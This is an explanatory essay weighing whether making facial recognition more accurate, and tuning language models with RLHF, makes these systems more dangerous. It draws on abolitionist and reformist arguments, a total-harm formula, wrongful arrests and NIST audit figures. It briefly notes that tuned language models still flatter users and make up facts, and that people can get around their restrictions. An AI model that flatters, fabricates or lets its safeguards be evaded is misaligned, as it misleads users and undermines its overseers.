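# Whether Making a Risky AI System Work Better Makes It More Dangerous

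## The two worries and the ideas needed to compare them

Some AI systems do harm when they fail and may also do harm when they work. Critics in two fields, facial recognition and the training of large language models, have argued that repairing such a system can leave the public worse off than leaving it faulty, and some in each field say the repair work has added to the danger. Facial recognition software compares face images to check or find out who someone is. It has made more errors on some groups of people than on others, and researchers have spent years narrowing the gap. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In their raw state they do not reliably do what people ask, and researchers who feared where AI was heading developed methods to make them do it.

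The worry about facial recognition starts from who operates it. Police forces, border agencies and landlords use the software to identify and watch people. If it often fails on dark-skinned faces, the errors can hurt people, but they also make the software less useful for watching dark-skinned people. Debiasing means reducing demographic disparities (differences in error rates between groups), usually by training on more varied images. It reduces the harm from those errors, but also the protection they gave from surveillance. Nabil Hassein, a software developer who supports abolishing police and prisons, asked in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) whose interests a system that reliably identifies Black people would serve, and answered that, for the foreseeable future, those who control the technology on a large scale will mostly be oppressors. Zoé Samudzi made the same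 case in The Daily Beast's *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*, asking why Black people should fight to become "more legible to a system designed to police us". The sociologist Ruha Benjamin, interviewed for Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020), expected better tools to bring little more than "a more honed injustice".

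Abolitionists hold that nobody should build or use facial recognition, at least for the foreseeable future. Reformists try to reduce its harms by improving or regulating it. The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a report sponsored by the US Department of Homeland Security and the FBI, is a clear example of the reformist position. Its committee recommended continued federal testing to reduce errors and disparities, and it judged a ban on all facial recognition under any condition to be unachievable in practice. Its members still agreed that the law should probably prohibit some uses. People who measure errors can also be abolitionists. Deborah Raji had co-written audits that exposed large error gaps in commercial face-analysis products before she appeared with Benjamin on Science Friday, where both guests wanted a ban.

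The worry about language models is mostly about speed. Alignment means getting an AI system to try to do what its designers or users intend. Capabilities are what a system can do, whether or not anyone wants it to. Many alignment researchers hoped to advance alignment faster than capabilities, so that safety methods would be ready before dangerous systems were. One of their methods was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. According to the critics, RLHF made models pleasant enough to sell, the sales attracted money and competitors, and the resulting race left less time for the harder problems. Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, tells this history in *What just happened?* (2026), where he counts the launch of ChatGPT among the events that have most accelerated AI. He says he cannot reliably work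 out whether the acceleration was bad for the world, and instead criticises the researchers' reasoning and a community that did not hold them to account.

The reformists are researchers who try to make frontier models (the most capable general models of their time) safer while companies keep building them. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and has since defended that work, is a prominent example. The abolitionists are campaigners who want to pause or stop the development of these models, though a pause counts as abolition only in the weaker sense of "not for the foreseeable future". Ngo does not fit fully into either group. In his essay, he credits the abolitionists with a courage that he finds lacking elsewhere in the alignment community, but he doubts their political judgement, and he still regards alignment as a real and extremely important problem.

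These two disputes belong to research communities that often don't address each other's arguments. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with those of 1,780 papers on AI safety. The ethics papers dealt largely with injustice and tangible harms, and the safety papers with risks expected from growing capabilities, although both groups of researchers were concerned about transparency and weak governance. This difference affects the evidence each side can offer. A critic of facial recognition can point to a wrongful arrest, but the gravest outcome that alignment researchers fear has not occurred, so arguments about it rest on forecasts.

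### How facial recognition works

A facial recognition program finds the face in a photograph, converts it into a list of numbers called a template, and compares that template with another to produce a similarity score. The National Academies point out that this score is not a probability. Each developer uses its own scale, so the same score from two products can mean quite different things. Guessing a person's age, sex or mood from a single photograph is a different task called classification, though people often call it facial recognition too.

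Verification compares one face with one record. A phone does this when its owner looks at it, and so does a passport gate that checks a traveller against their passport photograph. Identification compares one face with a whole database and returns the closest entries. It can reveal the name of a stranger who never agreed to be checked and may not know a camera was there.

In most applications the operator sets a match threshold, the score above which the system treats two images as the same person. A false match occurs when images of two different people score above the threshold, and a missed match when two images of one person score below it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches but more missed ones, so an operator who wants fewer of both needs a better algorithm or better photographs. The right setting depends on the consequences of each mistake. On a phone, a missed match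 means typing a passcode, while a false match lets a stranger in. In a police search, a missed match means losing a lead, while a false match can put an innocent person under suspicion. False matches are also more likely in a larger database, because it contains more people who look alike.

Criminal investigators usually work without a threshold. The software gives them a fixed number of the most similar faces, whether or not the person they want is in the database, and a human reviewer chooses among them or rejects them all. The reviewer may be untrained or short of time. An error rate for the algorithm alone is therefore only part of the information needed to judge a police search.

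Facial recognition software is now very accurate under good conditions. The National Academies report that, with high-quality photographs, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the correct entry among 12 million mugshots in 99.9 per cent of searches. Accuracy falls sharply with poorer photographs. In 2013 facial recognition failed to identify the Boston Marathon bombers, although their photographs were in government databases. In a repeat test a decade later, every algorithm found one of the bombers among 12 million mugshots using a partly blurred surveillance picture, and ten ranked the right face first. None succeeded with another picture, which was blurred, shadowed and taken from above.

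The National Academies separate concerns about poor performance from concerns about problematic use, and hold that the two need different remedies. Better algorithms can reduce false matches, but it takes rules, training or prohibitions to stop operators from identifying people they should not be identifying. Raji described a case of problematic use on Science Friday. The landlord of a rent-controlled building in Brooklyn, who had an incentive to evict tenants, wanted to install facial recognition. When Raji talked to the tenants, most of them Black, she learned that they feared the landlord would monitor their comings and goings, though an outsider might have assumed they were worried about accuracy or data security. An error-free system would have made that monitoring more effective.

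### How developers train and tune a language model

A language model begins as a program for continuing text. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run a huge amount of text, much of it from the web, through the model and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts well what comes next. The resulting model has a lot of knowledge but no consistent tendency to be helpful. It may follow a question with an answer or with five more questions, since both patterns occur on the web.

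Developers then tune the model by training it further on examples or human judgements, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. RLHF is one way of tuning. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described it as the main method then used to tune large language models before release. The paper also observed that RLHF was both a technique for studying alignment and a practical tool for commercial products. The dispute arises from this double role, because a model that follows instructions better is closer to what alignment researchers want and is also worth more to a customer.

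Tuning does not fully align a model. The models that Casper and colleagues surveyed still made up facts and flattered users, and people could still get around their restrictions. Even a well-aligned model may do what a user with bad intentions asks, just as an accurate face search can serve a bad landlord. Misuse is harm that people cause through a system that does what they ask.

### Four ways in which improvement could raise danger

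Critics in both fields often combine several claims when they say that a better system is more dangerous. Four of these claims need separating because different evidence is relevant to each.

A system may do harm each time it works correctly. Hassein cites the Baltimore police, who used facial recognition to identify people in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. For someone who thinks the police should not have been identifying those people, a correct match is itself the harm, and greater accuracy makes that harm more likely. The equivalent for a language model is a scam letter or malicious code that works as intended.

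People may also use a system more as it improves. This could increase the total harm even if most uses are harmless, provided the rest do enough damage. The growth can come from new customers or from existing customers doing more. The National Academies note that improved facial recognition algorithms have let operators search with poorer photographs, including those of people who were not cooperating when photographed.

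A third possibility is that political opposition may fade. Errors that fall on Black people unite those who object to surveillance itself with those who object only to unfair surveillance, and the second group may stop objecting once the errors are fixed. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop its facial recognition work, while Amazon and Microsoft paused sales to police. On Science Friday, Benjamin warned against taking the win and growing complacent, since schools and private companies could continue the surveillance. Abolitionists therefore distinguish changes that help an institution last from "non-reformist reforms", which are partial changes that weaken it.

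Lastly, the method of improvement may help someone build something more powerful. On this view, the improved system could itself be harmless, and the danger would lie in what its techniques, data or revenue make possible next. This is the main point of the complaint about RLHF. A milder version applies to facial recognition, where face images collected to improve fairness can be used for other purposes. The AI Now Institute has published an essay questioning whether researchers should collect more data about heavily surveilled people at all, when others can use the resulting tools to surveil them further.

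### A formula for total harm

A simple formula shows how the first two of these effects pull against the benefit of fewer errors:

H = N × [e × a + (1 − e) × b]

H is the total harm from a system over some period, and N is the number of uses. The error rate e is the share of uses that go wrong. The average harm is a for an error and b for a correct use. b is negative if correct uses do more good than harm.

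In an invented example, a system has 10,000 uses and an error rate of 5 per cent. Each error does 20 units of harm, in arbitrary units, and each correct use does 0.5. The 500 errors contribute 10,000 units and the 9,500 correct uses contribute 4,750, for a total of 14,750. Engineers then cut the error rate to 1 per cent. If use stays the same, the total falls to 6,950. If use triples, the total rises to 20,850, and the better system does more harm than the worse one did. Total harm stays the same if use grows to about 2.1 times its original level (14,750 divided by 6,950).

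That break-even point depends heavily on b. The table keeps the other invented numbers fixed and changes only the harm of a correct use.

| Harm per correct use (b) | Total at 5% errors | Total at 1% errors | Growth in use that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (a benefit) | 5,250 | −2,950 | None |
| 0 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 14,750 | 6,950 | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 57,500 | 51,500 | 1.12 times |

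Reformists and abolitionists disagree mostly about b and about how N changes as the system improves. A reformist who thinks of missing children found and airport queues shortened may take b to be negative, in which case wider use is good once errors are rare enough. An abolitionist who thinks of protesters and tenants takes b to be large, so even modest growth in use cancels the gain from fewer errors. Both can accept the same measurements of e. They may also disagree about N for reasons unrelated to surveillance, for instance because one believes that accuracy drives sales and the other that price and law do.

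Hassein's argument needs refining because e counts false matches and missed matches together. A missed match may do no harm to the person the police are looking for, and may even be a relief. When an error does less harm than a correct use (a is smaller than b), cutting the error rate raises total harm even if use of the system doesn't increase. The formula also assumes that each correct use adds the same amount of harm, which may not be true. The National Academies warn that an operator can combine matches over time into a dossier of someone's activities and associations. In that case b grows with N, and the break-even point comes sooner.

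For a language model, N is the number of tasks, e is the share of tasks in which the model departs from what its designers or users intended, and b is an average over everything from homework help to fraud. The formula fits less well here. A single catastrophic failure could outweigh all ordinary uses together, so the average harm per error means little without an estimate of how likely that failure is. The formula also leaves out the harm done by a more powerful successor. Including it would require estimating H for the later system and the counterfactual effect of the improvement, that is, how much sooner the successor arrived, or how much more capable it was, because of the work on the earlier model.

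## The case against making facial recognition more accurate

Hassein accepts that facial recognition works badly on Black faces. As a programmer, he knows how bias gets into code, and he sympathises with Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had to wear a white mask for the software in one of her own art projects to detect her. He supports the League's goals "abstractly", but objects to what happens once a particular institution has the improved software.

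### Who runs the system and what it is for

As an abolitionist, Hassein worries most about state cameras that use facial recognition to identify people automatically, including police body cameras. He cites Georgetown University researchers who found that half of American adults were in a police face database, partly because the databases draw on driving licence photographs. Police who acquired a better algorithm would therefore need to collect few new photographs.

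Hassein also thinks it is clear that police will never use technology they control to hold themselves to account or to benefit Black people, and he points to the racially biased predictive models that courts use in bail and sentencing decisions. Much of his conclusion depends on this premise. A reader who believes that police facial recognition searches sometimes benefit Black people, for instance by finding the killer of a Black victim, will not accept the premise as stated.

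If the premise holds, poor recognition can protect people. When the software cannot find a face in a picture, the police cannot use it to identify the person, so someone in a crowd stays anonymous a little longer. Hassein claims only "some temporary advantages" for this. He would deliberately add to these advantages with glasses that hide the wearer's face from cameras and techniques that cause models to misclassify images. He also suggests that Black people demand a ban on police use of the software instead of asking for it to recognise them.

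The claim about protection applies only to some kinds of failure, a limit that Hassein does not set. Buolamwini's mask is an example of failed detection, where the software registers no face at all. Failed detections and missed matches hide people, but a false match exposes the wrong person, and software that works poorly on dark skin may fail in either way.

In a 2019 essay in The Daily Beast, Zoé Samudzi calls any help in making facial recognition more accurate "at best, a pyrrhic victory". The essay describes how better pictures of dark skin once helped a state to control people. In the 1950s Kodak calibrated its colour film to light skin, using a photograph of a white employee as the standard. Polaroid later sold an identity-card camera, the ID-2, with a flash boosted by 42 per cent to make up for the extra light that dark skin absorbs. South Africa's apartheid government used it to photograph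 Black people for the passbooks that tracked and restricted their movement. The photographer Adam Broomberg believes that Polaroid designed the camera for this purpose. Samudzi mentions another possible motive, winning business from confectionery and furniture companies unhappy with how Kodak film showed dark chocolate and dark wood. The apartheid government gained from the correction whatever Polaroid intended.

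### Objections that perfect accuracy would not remove

Hassein objects to the people who hold the technology, and he ends by urging the oppressed to take over oppressive tools for their own purposes. Luke Stark, who worked at Microsoft Research when he wrote *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), objects to the technology whoever holds it. The software has to turn a face into numbers before it can compare that face with others. Stark places this step in a long history of scientists and officials measuring bodies, sorting people by the measurements, and then presenting the inferior position of some groups as natural. He borrows the sociologist Simone Browne's term "digital epidermalization" for the way such systems impose race on a body. Stark thinks a system that mapped every face with "technical perfection" would still be discriminatory, and would push even a society without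 racism towards becoming racist.

Stark compares facial recognition to plutonium, which is inherently toxic, whatever its handlers intend, and whose few civilian uses, such as powering space probes, are rare enough to control tightly. He rejects most of the supposed benefits of facial recognition. He likens using it for policing to demolishing an ordinary office building with a tactical nuclear weapon, and using it to confirm identity online to heating homes with plutonium when other fuels would do. He argues that playful apps that animate a user's face get people accustomed to being scanned and help companies to recognise every kind of face. He leaves room for only one use, a device for visually impaired people, under regulation like that for medical devices.

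Stark's claim about numbers is hard to accept in full. A passport gate computes one similarity score for two pictures and need not assign the traveller to a race. Several of his examples of racial sorting are photo filters that don't identify anyone, such as one in FaceApp that made users "hot" by lightening their skin. But one can argue for treating the technology like plutonium without this claim, simply on the grounds that the harms are grave and other tools can provide most of the benefits.

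Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, and Evan Selinger, a philosopher, reach that judgement by asking how faces differ from other means of identification. Hartzog and Selinger (2018), in *Facial Recognition Is the Perfect Tool for Oppression*, call the technology "the most uniquely dangerous surveillance mechanism ever invented". They give five reasons for singling it out:

- People can hardly hide or change their faces, and a distant camera can capture them.
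- Governments and companies already hold large collections of named faces, from driving licences to social media profiles.
- The cameras are already in place, on streets and on police uniforms.
- Once a database exists, a few lines of code can turn it to searching live video.
- A face connects what a person does under their own name with what they do anonymously.

Face-matching software may be close to being the last missing part of a surveillance system. If so, improving it would help a government watch its population more than an equal improvement in fingerprint matching would, because fingerprints still have to be collected from people one at a time.

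People stand to lose their obscurity, the ordinary condition of being seen in public by strangers who do not know who you are. Human memory holds only so many faces, so for most of history nobody needed a law to protect obscurity. Hartzog's later article, *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, adds that harmless-looking uses wear down people's expectation of obscurity and that American law largely no longer protects it.

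Hartzog and Selinger also argue that rules will not be enough. Consent means little when nobody has the time to manage every request for their data. Many privacy laws restrict how organisations collect faces but not what they do with them, or restrict companies but not the government. Delivering the advertised benefits would require more cameras and bigger databases, and each well-publicised success would tempt the authorities to expand the technology's use. The scholar Judith Donath had proposed that the law instead prohibit harmful activities, whatever technology people use for them. Hartzog and Selinger favour this approach for almost every other digital technology, but for facial recognition they would add a ban comparable to the Ottawa Treaty on landmines. Most of their argument is a prediction about institutions. It would be wrong if legislators could write limits on facial recognition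 that held for decades, and Hartzog and Selinger cite the record of American privacy law as evidence that they can't.

### Bias as a diversion

In *The Seductive Diversion of ‘Solving’ Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum (2018) argue that bias receives too much attention. They agree that it is real, but they see it as a social problem whose causes engineers obscure when they treat it as a computational one. Like Hassein, they worry that reducing bias can backfire, because designers who equalise the representation of women of colour in a face dataset end up "perfecting vast instruments of surveillance and classification" and making those women easier for machines to read.

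They think the most dangerous problem is that work on bias distracts people from larger questions. Companies present the spread of AI as inevitable, which lets them admit to bias with little risk to themselves. The admission makes the problem look smaller than it is and gives experts something to work on. Since no technical repair can fully remove a social problem, the work never ends, and companies can count each small gain in fairness as a victory. Meanwhile, few people ask whether anyone should build the system at all.

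This argument depends on attention being so scarce that work on bias takes time from the larger question. Individual researchers can often pursue both. Raji, for example, measured bias in commercial products and also wanted a ban. But Powles and Nissenbaum are writing about the whole public debate, including law and the media, which may not have enough attention for both even if a few researchers do.

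Os Keyes and colleagues made a similar point through satire. Their *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), written like an ordinary computing paper, describes an algorithm that selects elderly people to be ground into a nutritious slurry, as a remedy for hunger and an ageing population. The researchers in the story audit the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency, find that it falls short, and fix it. The fixed algorithm selects people from every group except white cisgender men more often than before, which makes it more ethical by the audit's standards.

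The satire relies on a real gap in fairness testing. Comparing error rates between groups measures how evenly a system's mistakes are distributed, but not whether the system should be used at all. In the formula for total harm, such a test measures e but not b, the harm of a correct use. The satire leaves no doubt that b is high, because it uses an example that nobody would defend. A supporter of facial recognition can therefore accept that audits have this gap and still deny that identifying a robbery suspect is comparable to mulching.

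Keyes and a new group of co-authors have since extended the satire to language models. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger et al., 2026) mocks pluralistic alignment, which is research on tuning models to reflect the differing values of many communities. Its fictional company asks each community whom it would like to see mulched and measures success by how closely the algorithm matches the answers. Anyone selected has ten seconds to appeal. In a serious footnote, Hong and colleagues say that they do not regard all alignment work as evil. They object to treating values as a technical problem when doing so lets harmful systems keep operating.

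### Gathering faces in the name of inclusion

Debiasing requires collecting more photographs. In October 2019 the New York Daily News reported how contractors for Google had collected them. Google wanted the face unlock feature of its coming Pixel 4 phone to work on a wide range of faces, and it had hired workers through the staffing company Randstad to scan people in American cities in exchange for $5 gift cards. *Google has suspended its controversial ‘field research’ that allegedly scanned homeless people* (Hollister, 2019) relates the newspaper's report that one agency targeted homeless people in Atlanta and misled students into thinking they were only testing a new app. Fortune's *Why did Google offer black people $5 to harvest their faces* (2019) describes a "selfie game" in which people followed a dot around a phone's screen while the phone captured their images, which the workers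 did not make clear.

Google suspended the programme and opened an investigation. It confirmed hiring the contractors but did not confirm the individual allegations, and said the conduct described would have broken its requirements on truthfulness and consent. Atlanta's city attorney, Nina Hickson, wrote to Google that the possible exploitation of vulnerable residents for the company's commercial interest was "profoundly alarming".

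Unlocking a phone is about as harmless as facial recognition gets. It involves only verification, and a phone that fails on dark skin is a worse product for its Black owners. If the allegations are true, the harm came from collecting the data and fell on the people the programme was supposed to include. A reformist can answer that honest explanations and decent pay would have prevented most of it. Malkia Devich Cyril, the founder of the racial justice organisation MediaJustice, rejected that answer in Stanford CIS's *Google reportedly targeted people with 'dark skin' to improve facial recognition*. For Cyril, no amount of money or informed consent could justify producing a weakly regulated technology already in use against the rights of millions, and nobody should aim to make it easier to use against people of colour.

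### Losing freedom without interference

Suppose a city's police own an accurate system and never abuse it. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought of a free choice as a set of open doors, and on his view the residents seem to have lost nothing, since nobody has closed a door to them. Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will, so that people walk through only because the doorkeeper allows it. Pettit calls this condition domination and defines freedom as its absence. The name "republican" refers to a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, where the standard example of an unfree person was a slave, who remained a slave even if a kindly master never interfered.

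Huynh-Watkins and Newell (2024), in *Abstracting Injustice*, apply this idea to police use of facial recognition in the United States. They want scholars of surveillance to look at what the police could do to people as well as what they have done. The formula for total harm multiplies harm by the number of uses, so it leaves out a dominating power that nobody has used. Greater accuracy extends such a power. If the software fails on someone's face, police cannot easily pick that person out of a crowd, but once it works they can do so whenever they like.

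Domination also differs from the chilling effect that Hartzog and Selinger describe, in which people who suspect surveillance change their behaviour. A person who has never heard of the cameras has no reason to change their behaviour, but is still in the doorkeeper's power. Fear may still matter in its own right. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, asks whether members of minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers are unfree because they believe they are, and gives a qualified yes.

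Huynh-Watkins and Newell use "antipower" to mean people's ability to resist arbitrary interference. They draw on the legal scholar Julie Cohen's idea that gaps in surveillance can help provide it. The concept puts Hassein's "temporary advantages" into philosophical terms, because software that does not register some faces leaves such a gap by accident.

But the argument from domination does not by itself justify abolition. Power need not dominate people who effectively control it, so a republican could accept facial recognition under strong enough public control. Hassein and Samudzi do not believe that Black Americans have that kind of control over the police. The argument is also a poor reason to leave errors uncorrected, because an officer who can arrest someone based on a wrong match holds arbitrary power too. Huynh-Watkins and Newell count the arrest of innocent people among the injustices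 that concern them.

### The people whom errors harm now

Those arrests are the weakest point in the abolitionist case. A person jailed because of a false match is not helped by the software's failure to identify other people. Samudzi addresses this objection without playing down the errors. She cites trials by London's Metropolitan Police in which 98.1 per cent of identifications were false, and a test in which Amazon's software matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots of other people.

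She replies that the software is not the root of the problem. American police already arrest Black people for "fitting the description", and she holds that the prison system exists less to catch the right person than to maintain a pool of labour. If so, police with perfect software would find other grounds for arresting innocent people. This may be true of the system as a whole, but accuracy could still matter to one man. If the police arrested him only because the software returned his photograph, a better algorithm might have prevented the arrest.

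Hassein's stronger reply is to forbid police use. A ban would end false matches along with correct ones, so it would protect the wrongly accused better than any repair. Hartzog and Selinger also treat errors as a reason for prohibition. They quote Clare Garvie, a researcher on police face recognition, who imagines a body camera wrongly flagging a passer-by as a threat when an officer has an instant to decide whether to draw a weapon. But a ban takes time to win. Some American cities have restricted police use, but people elsewhere have to live with the software while the campaign goes on.

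Cyril answers that facial recognition fuels racial bias "whether it's racist because it's accurate or because it's inaccurate". Even if both kinds of harm are real, they may differ greatly in size. Jailing someone for weeks for another person's crime is worse than many correct identifications, though perhaps not worse than identifying everyone at a protest.

Refusing to work on accuracy is also a milder position than wanting the errors to stay. Hassein says he has no reason to support technology that helps the state recognise his community. Someone can decline to help for that reason without hoping that the software keeps accusing innocent people. Anyone who wants to stop others from fixing it would also have to show that accurate surveillance would do more harm than the false matches do, or that repairs would delay a ban long enough to do more harm than they prevent. Neither Hassein nor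 Samudzi tries to estimate these harms.

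## The case for measuring and reducing facial recognition errors

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black father of two, outside his home while his family watched. They held him for about 30 hours over a theft he had not committed. Reformists base their case on people like Williams, who had no ban to protect him and needed better facial recognition software or more careful detectives.

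### Two wrongful arrests

Williams sued with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), whose *First Amended Complaint* (2023) gives his side's account of the investigation. A shop's camera had filmed a man stealing five watches. It filmed him from above in poor light, and a baseball cap shaded his face. A detective sent a still to the Michigan State Police, whose software returned Williams's expired driving licence photo as a possible match. The state also held his current licence photo, which did not come up as a likely match. The state police warned in their report, partly in red ink, that the result was only an investigative lead and did not justify an arrest.

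According to the complaint, Detroit's detectives then skipped most of the work that such a lead requires. They did not ask how confident the software was or which other faces it had returned. They also did not check where Williams had been, though he was driving home from work outside the city at the time. The police never got an identification from anyone who was there, including a shop assistant who had spoken to the thief. They showed a photo line-up to a security consultant who had only watched the footage and already knew about the software's match. The warrant request left these facts out. James Craig, then the police chief, called it "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

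Angela Lipps, a white grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, accused her of bank fraud. A woman had used a fake identity card at banks in the area. According to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026), police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photo on the card through their software, which led them to Lipps. Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo police had also run the banks' surveillance pictures. Fargo's police chief later pointed out that the photo on a fake card may not show the person carrying it.

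Lipps says she had never been to North Dakota. In a lawsuit described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), she alleges that her build, features and tattoos differed from those of the woman on camera, and that the detective sought a warrant without a thorough investigation. She was released on Christmas Eve 2025, after her bank records placed her in Tennessee, and found she had lost her home and car. It is hard to tell how much the software contributed to her detention, because she spent some months in a Tennessee jail while the authorities there dealt with alleged probation violations in an unrelated case, and a prosecutor and a judge had approved the Fargo warrant, as FindLaw notes. She is seeking $10 million. The city denies her allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the suit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo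 Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

A more accurate algorithm, or one that refused to search with such a poor picture, might have spared Williams but might not have helped Lipps. If the fake card carried her photograph, the software matched it correctly, and the only mistake was the detectives' inference.

Careless police work is common in these cases. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) summarises a Washington Post investigation of eight wrongful arrests. Police failed to check alibis in six and to collect key evidence in five. In one case they ignored DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. Nobody knows how many such arrests have occurred, since most departments do not have to report using the software and few keep records of its use. The Federation of American Scientists'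 *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine in the United States by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In KVRR's *ACLU says police need to put in more work to their investigations*, an ACLU lawyer said Lipps's arrest was about the twelfth.

### The audits of 2018 and 2019

Wrongful arrests come to light one at a time, often because the victim sues, but an audit can find a pattern of errors without waiting for victims. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ that guess a person's sex from a photograph. They collected pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and graded each person's skin as darker or lighter. The products guessed correctly for 88 to 94 per cent of the pictures overall, but Gizmodo reported that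 they got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong up to 34.7 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

*Gender Shades* tested how well products classified people by sex. It did not measure false matches, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how often a police search will name the wrong person. The study did show that a vendor could sell a product with a good average score without noticing, or without mentioning, that it failed in three out of ten cases for one group.

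Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) to find out whether public criticism had made a difference. They retested the three companies named in *Gender Shades* and added Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in 2018? | Error in *Gender Shades* | Error in the retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
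| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within months, and their errors on darker-skinned women had at least halved. Amazon and Kairos, which had not been named, had error rates close to the named companies' original ones. This is good but not conclusive evidence that naming companies leads them to reduce errors. The sample was only five companies, and there were no earlier figures to show whether Amazon and Kairos were improving too. The named companies also knew what kind of test to prepare for. Still, the results show that large disparities were not inherent in the technology. Microsoft had removed most of its gap, largely by diversifying its training images.

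The first large public study of disparities in face matching itself came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that tests the industry's algorithms. In 2019 it examined 189 algorithms from 99 developers. Privacy SOS explains that the algorithms used different scoring scales, so the researchers set each one's threshold to give a fixed rate of false matches for white men, such as one in 10,000, and then measured the other groups at that threshold. Findley's *Why Racial Bias is Prevalent in Facial Recognition Technology* reports that many algorithms misidentified Black and East Asian faces at 10 to 100 times the rate for white faces, which at the top of that range turns a false match rate of one in 10,000 into one in 100.

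The algorithms varied widely. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* stresses that the most accurate technologies showed "undetectable" differences between groups. That finding covered some of the algorithms for searching databases. It supports the reformists as much as the industry, because buyers needed the audit to tell which systems had small disparities, and a police force that can buy one of these has little excuse for buying one with a large disparity.

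### The newest figures

NIST has continued testing, and overall accuracy has improved greatly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that errors have roughly halved every two years for decades. As of 30 March 2026, the best algorithm for comparing two mugshots missed about one true match in 500 at a threshold that allowed only one false match in a million comparisons. In searches of a database of 1.6 million mugshots, the best algorithm of early 2025 missed about one true match in 2,000 and returned a false match in about one search in 300. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a vendor, says its algorithm in NIST's August 2026 results made over 40 per cent fewer errors than its 2025 entry in searches of border and visa photographs.

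Errors have become rarer, but disparities between groups remain. They are fairly small for missed matches and large for false matches. In NIST's table of March 2025, the ten best algorithms produced on average about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans. Their false match rate was 4.6 times higher for women than for men, and 2.9 times higher for people over 65 than for those aged 20 to 35. Because these differences compound, the top algorithm wrongly matched about one pair in 50 among West African women over 65, compared with about one in 15,000 among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50.

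NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between faces. These errors occur even in pristine photographs, so better cameras alone will not close the gap between demographic groups. An algorithm trained on few faces from one group may never learn the features that distinguish people in that group.

The Federation gives several reasons for caution about the exact ratios. The narrowest groups have the fewest photographs, so their error rates are noisy, and the ratio of two such rates is noisier still. Countries also differ in the cameras they use for visa photographs and in how often they attach the wrong name to a picture. The chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that in practice his company finds a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups. Even so, the Federation says researchers clearly agree that the differences are real.

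The ratio between two groups' error rates can also stay the same while the harm shrinks. If errors fall from 4 to 2 per cent for women and from 2 to 1 per cent for men, the rate for women is still twice the rate for men, but the gap has halved from two percentage points to one. For unlocking phones, errors may become so rare that the ratio hardly matters. The Federation thinks it is too early to say the same of criminal investigations, where errors remain common and a high ratio in good conditions may persist in bad ones.

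Some companies have been more successful than others at reducing the ratio as well as the errors. The Federation followed eight that had each submitted at least four versions of their software to NIST. Toshiba, IDEMIA and Rank One Computing had reduced their disparities by race, sex and age. SenseTime's had grown, and the other four had mixed results. There is also no simple method for reducing disparities. One research dataset contained equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. In some experiments, balanced data did not produce equal accuracy. The Federation concludes that developers can reduce disparities but cannot yet eliminate them.

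### Why laboratory accuracy can fail in the field

The photographs in NIST's tests are much better than those in most criminal investigations. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates mostly to excellent mugshots, taken by an attendant with the subject's cooperation. The Federation found that the best mugshot algorithm of 2026 missed about one match in 500 with mugshots, but one in 30 with pictures from a self-service kiosk. Pictures from shop cameras are harder still to match. Craig, the Detroit chief, once estimated that the software would misidentify people 96 per cent of the time if his officers used it on its own. His figure was a guess about results from his department's pictures, but no public test includes enough pictures of that kind to measure the actual rate.

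Larger databases also produce more false matches. If each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a false match, a search of 12 million photographs would turn up about 12 wrong faces on average. A phone compares its owner's face with only one record, so the owner may never encounter an error. A stricter threshold would remove most of the false matches in the larger search, but it would also miss more correct ones. A group with more photographs in the database will suffer more false matches, because there are more chances of a resemblance. In a city whose police arrest Black residents disproportionately, a mugshot database would therefore produce extra false matches for Black people even if the algorithm treated every face alike.

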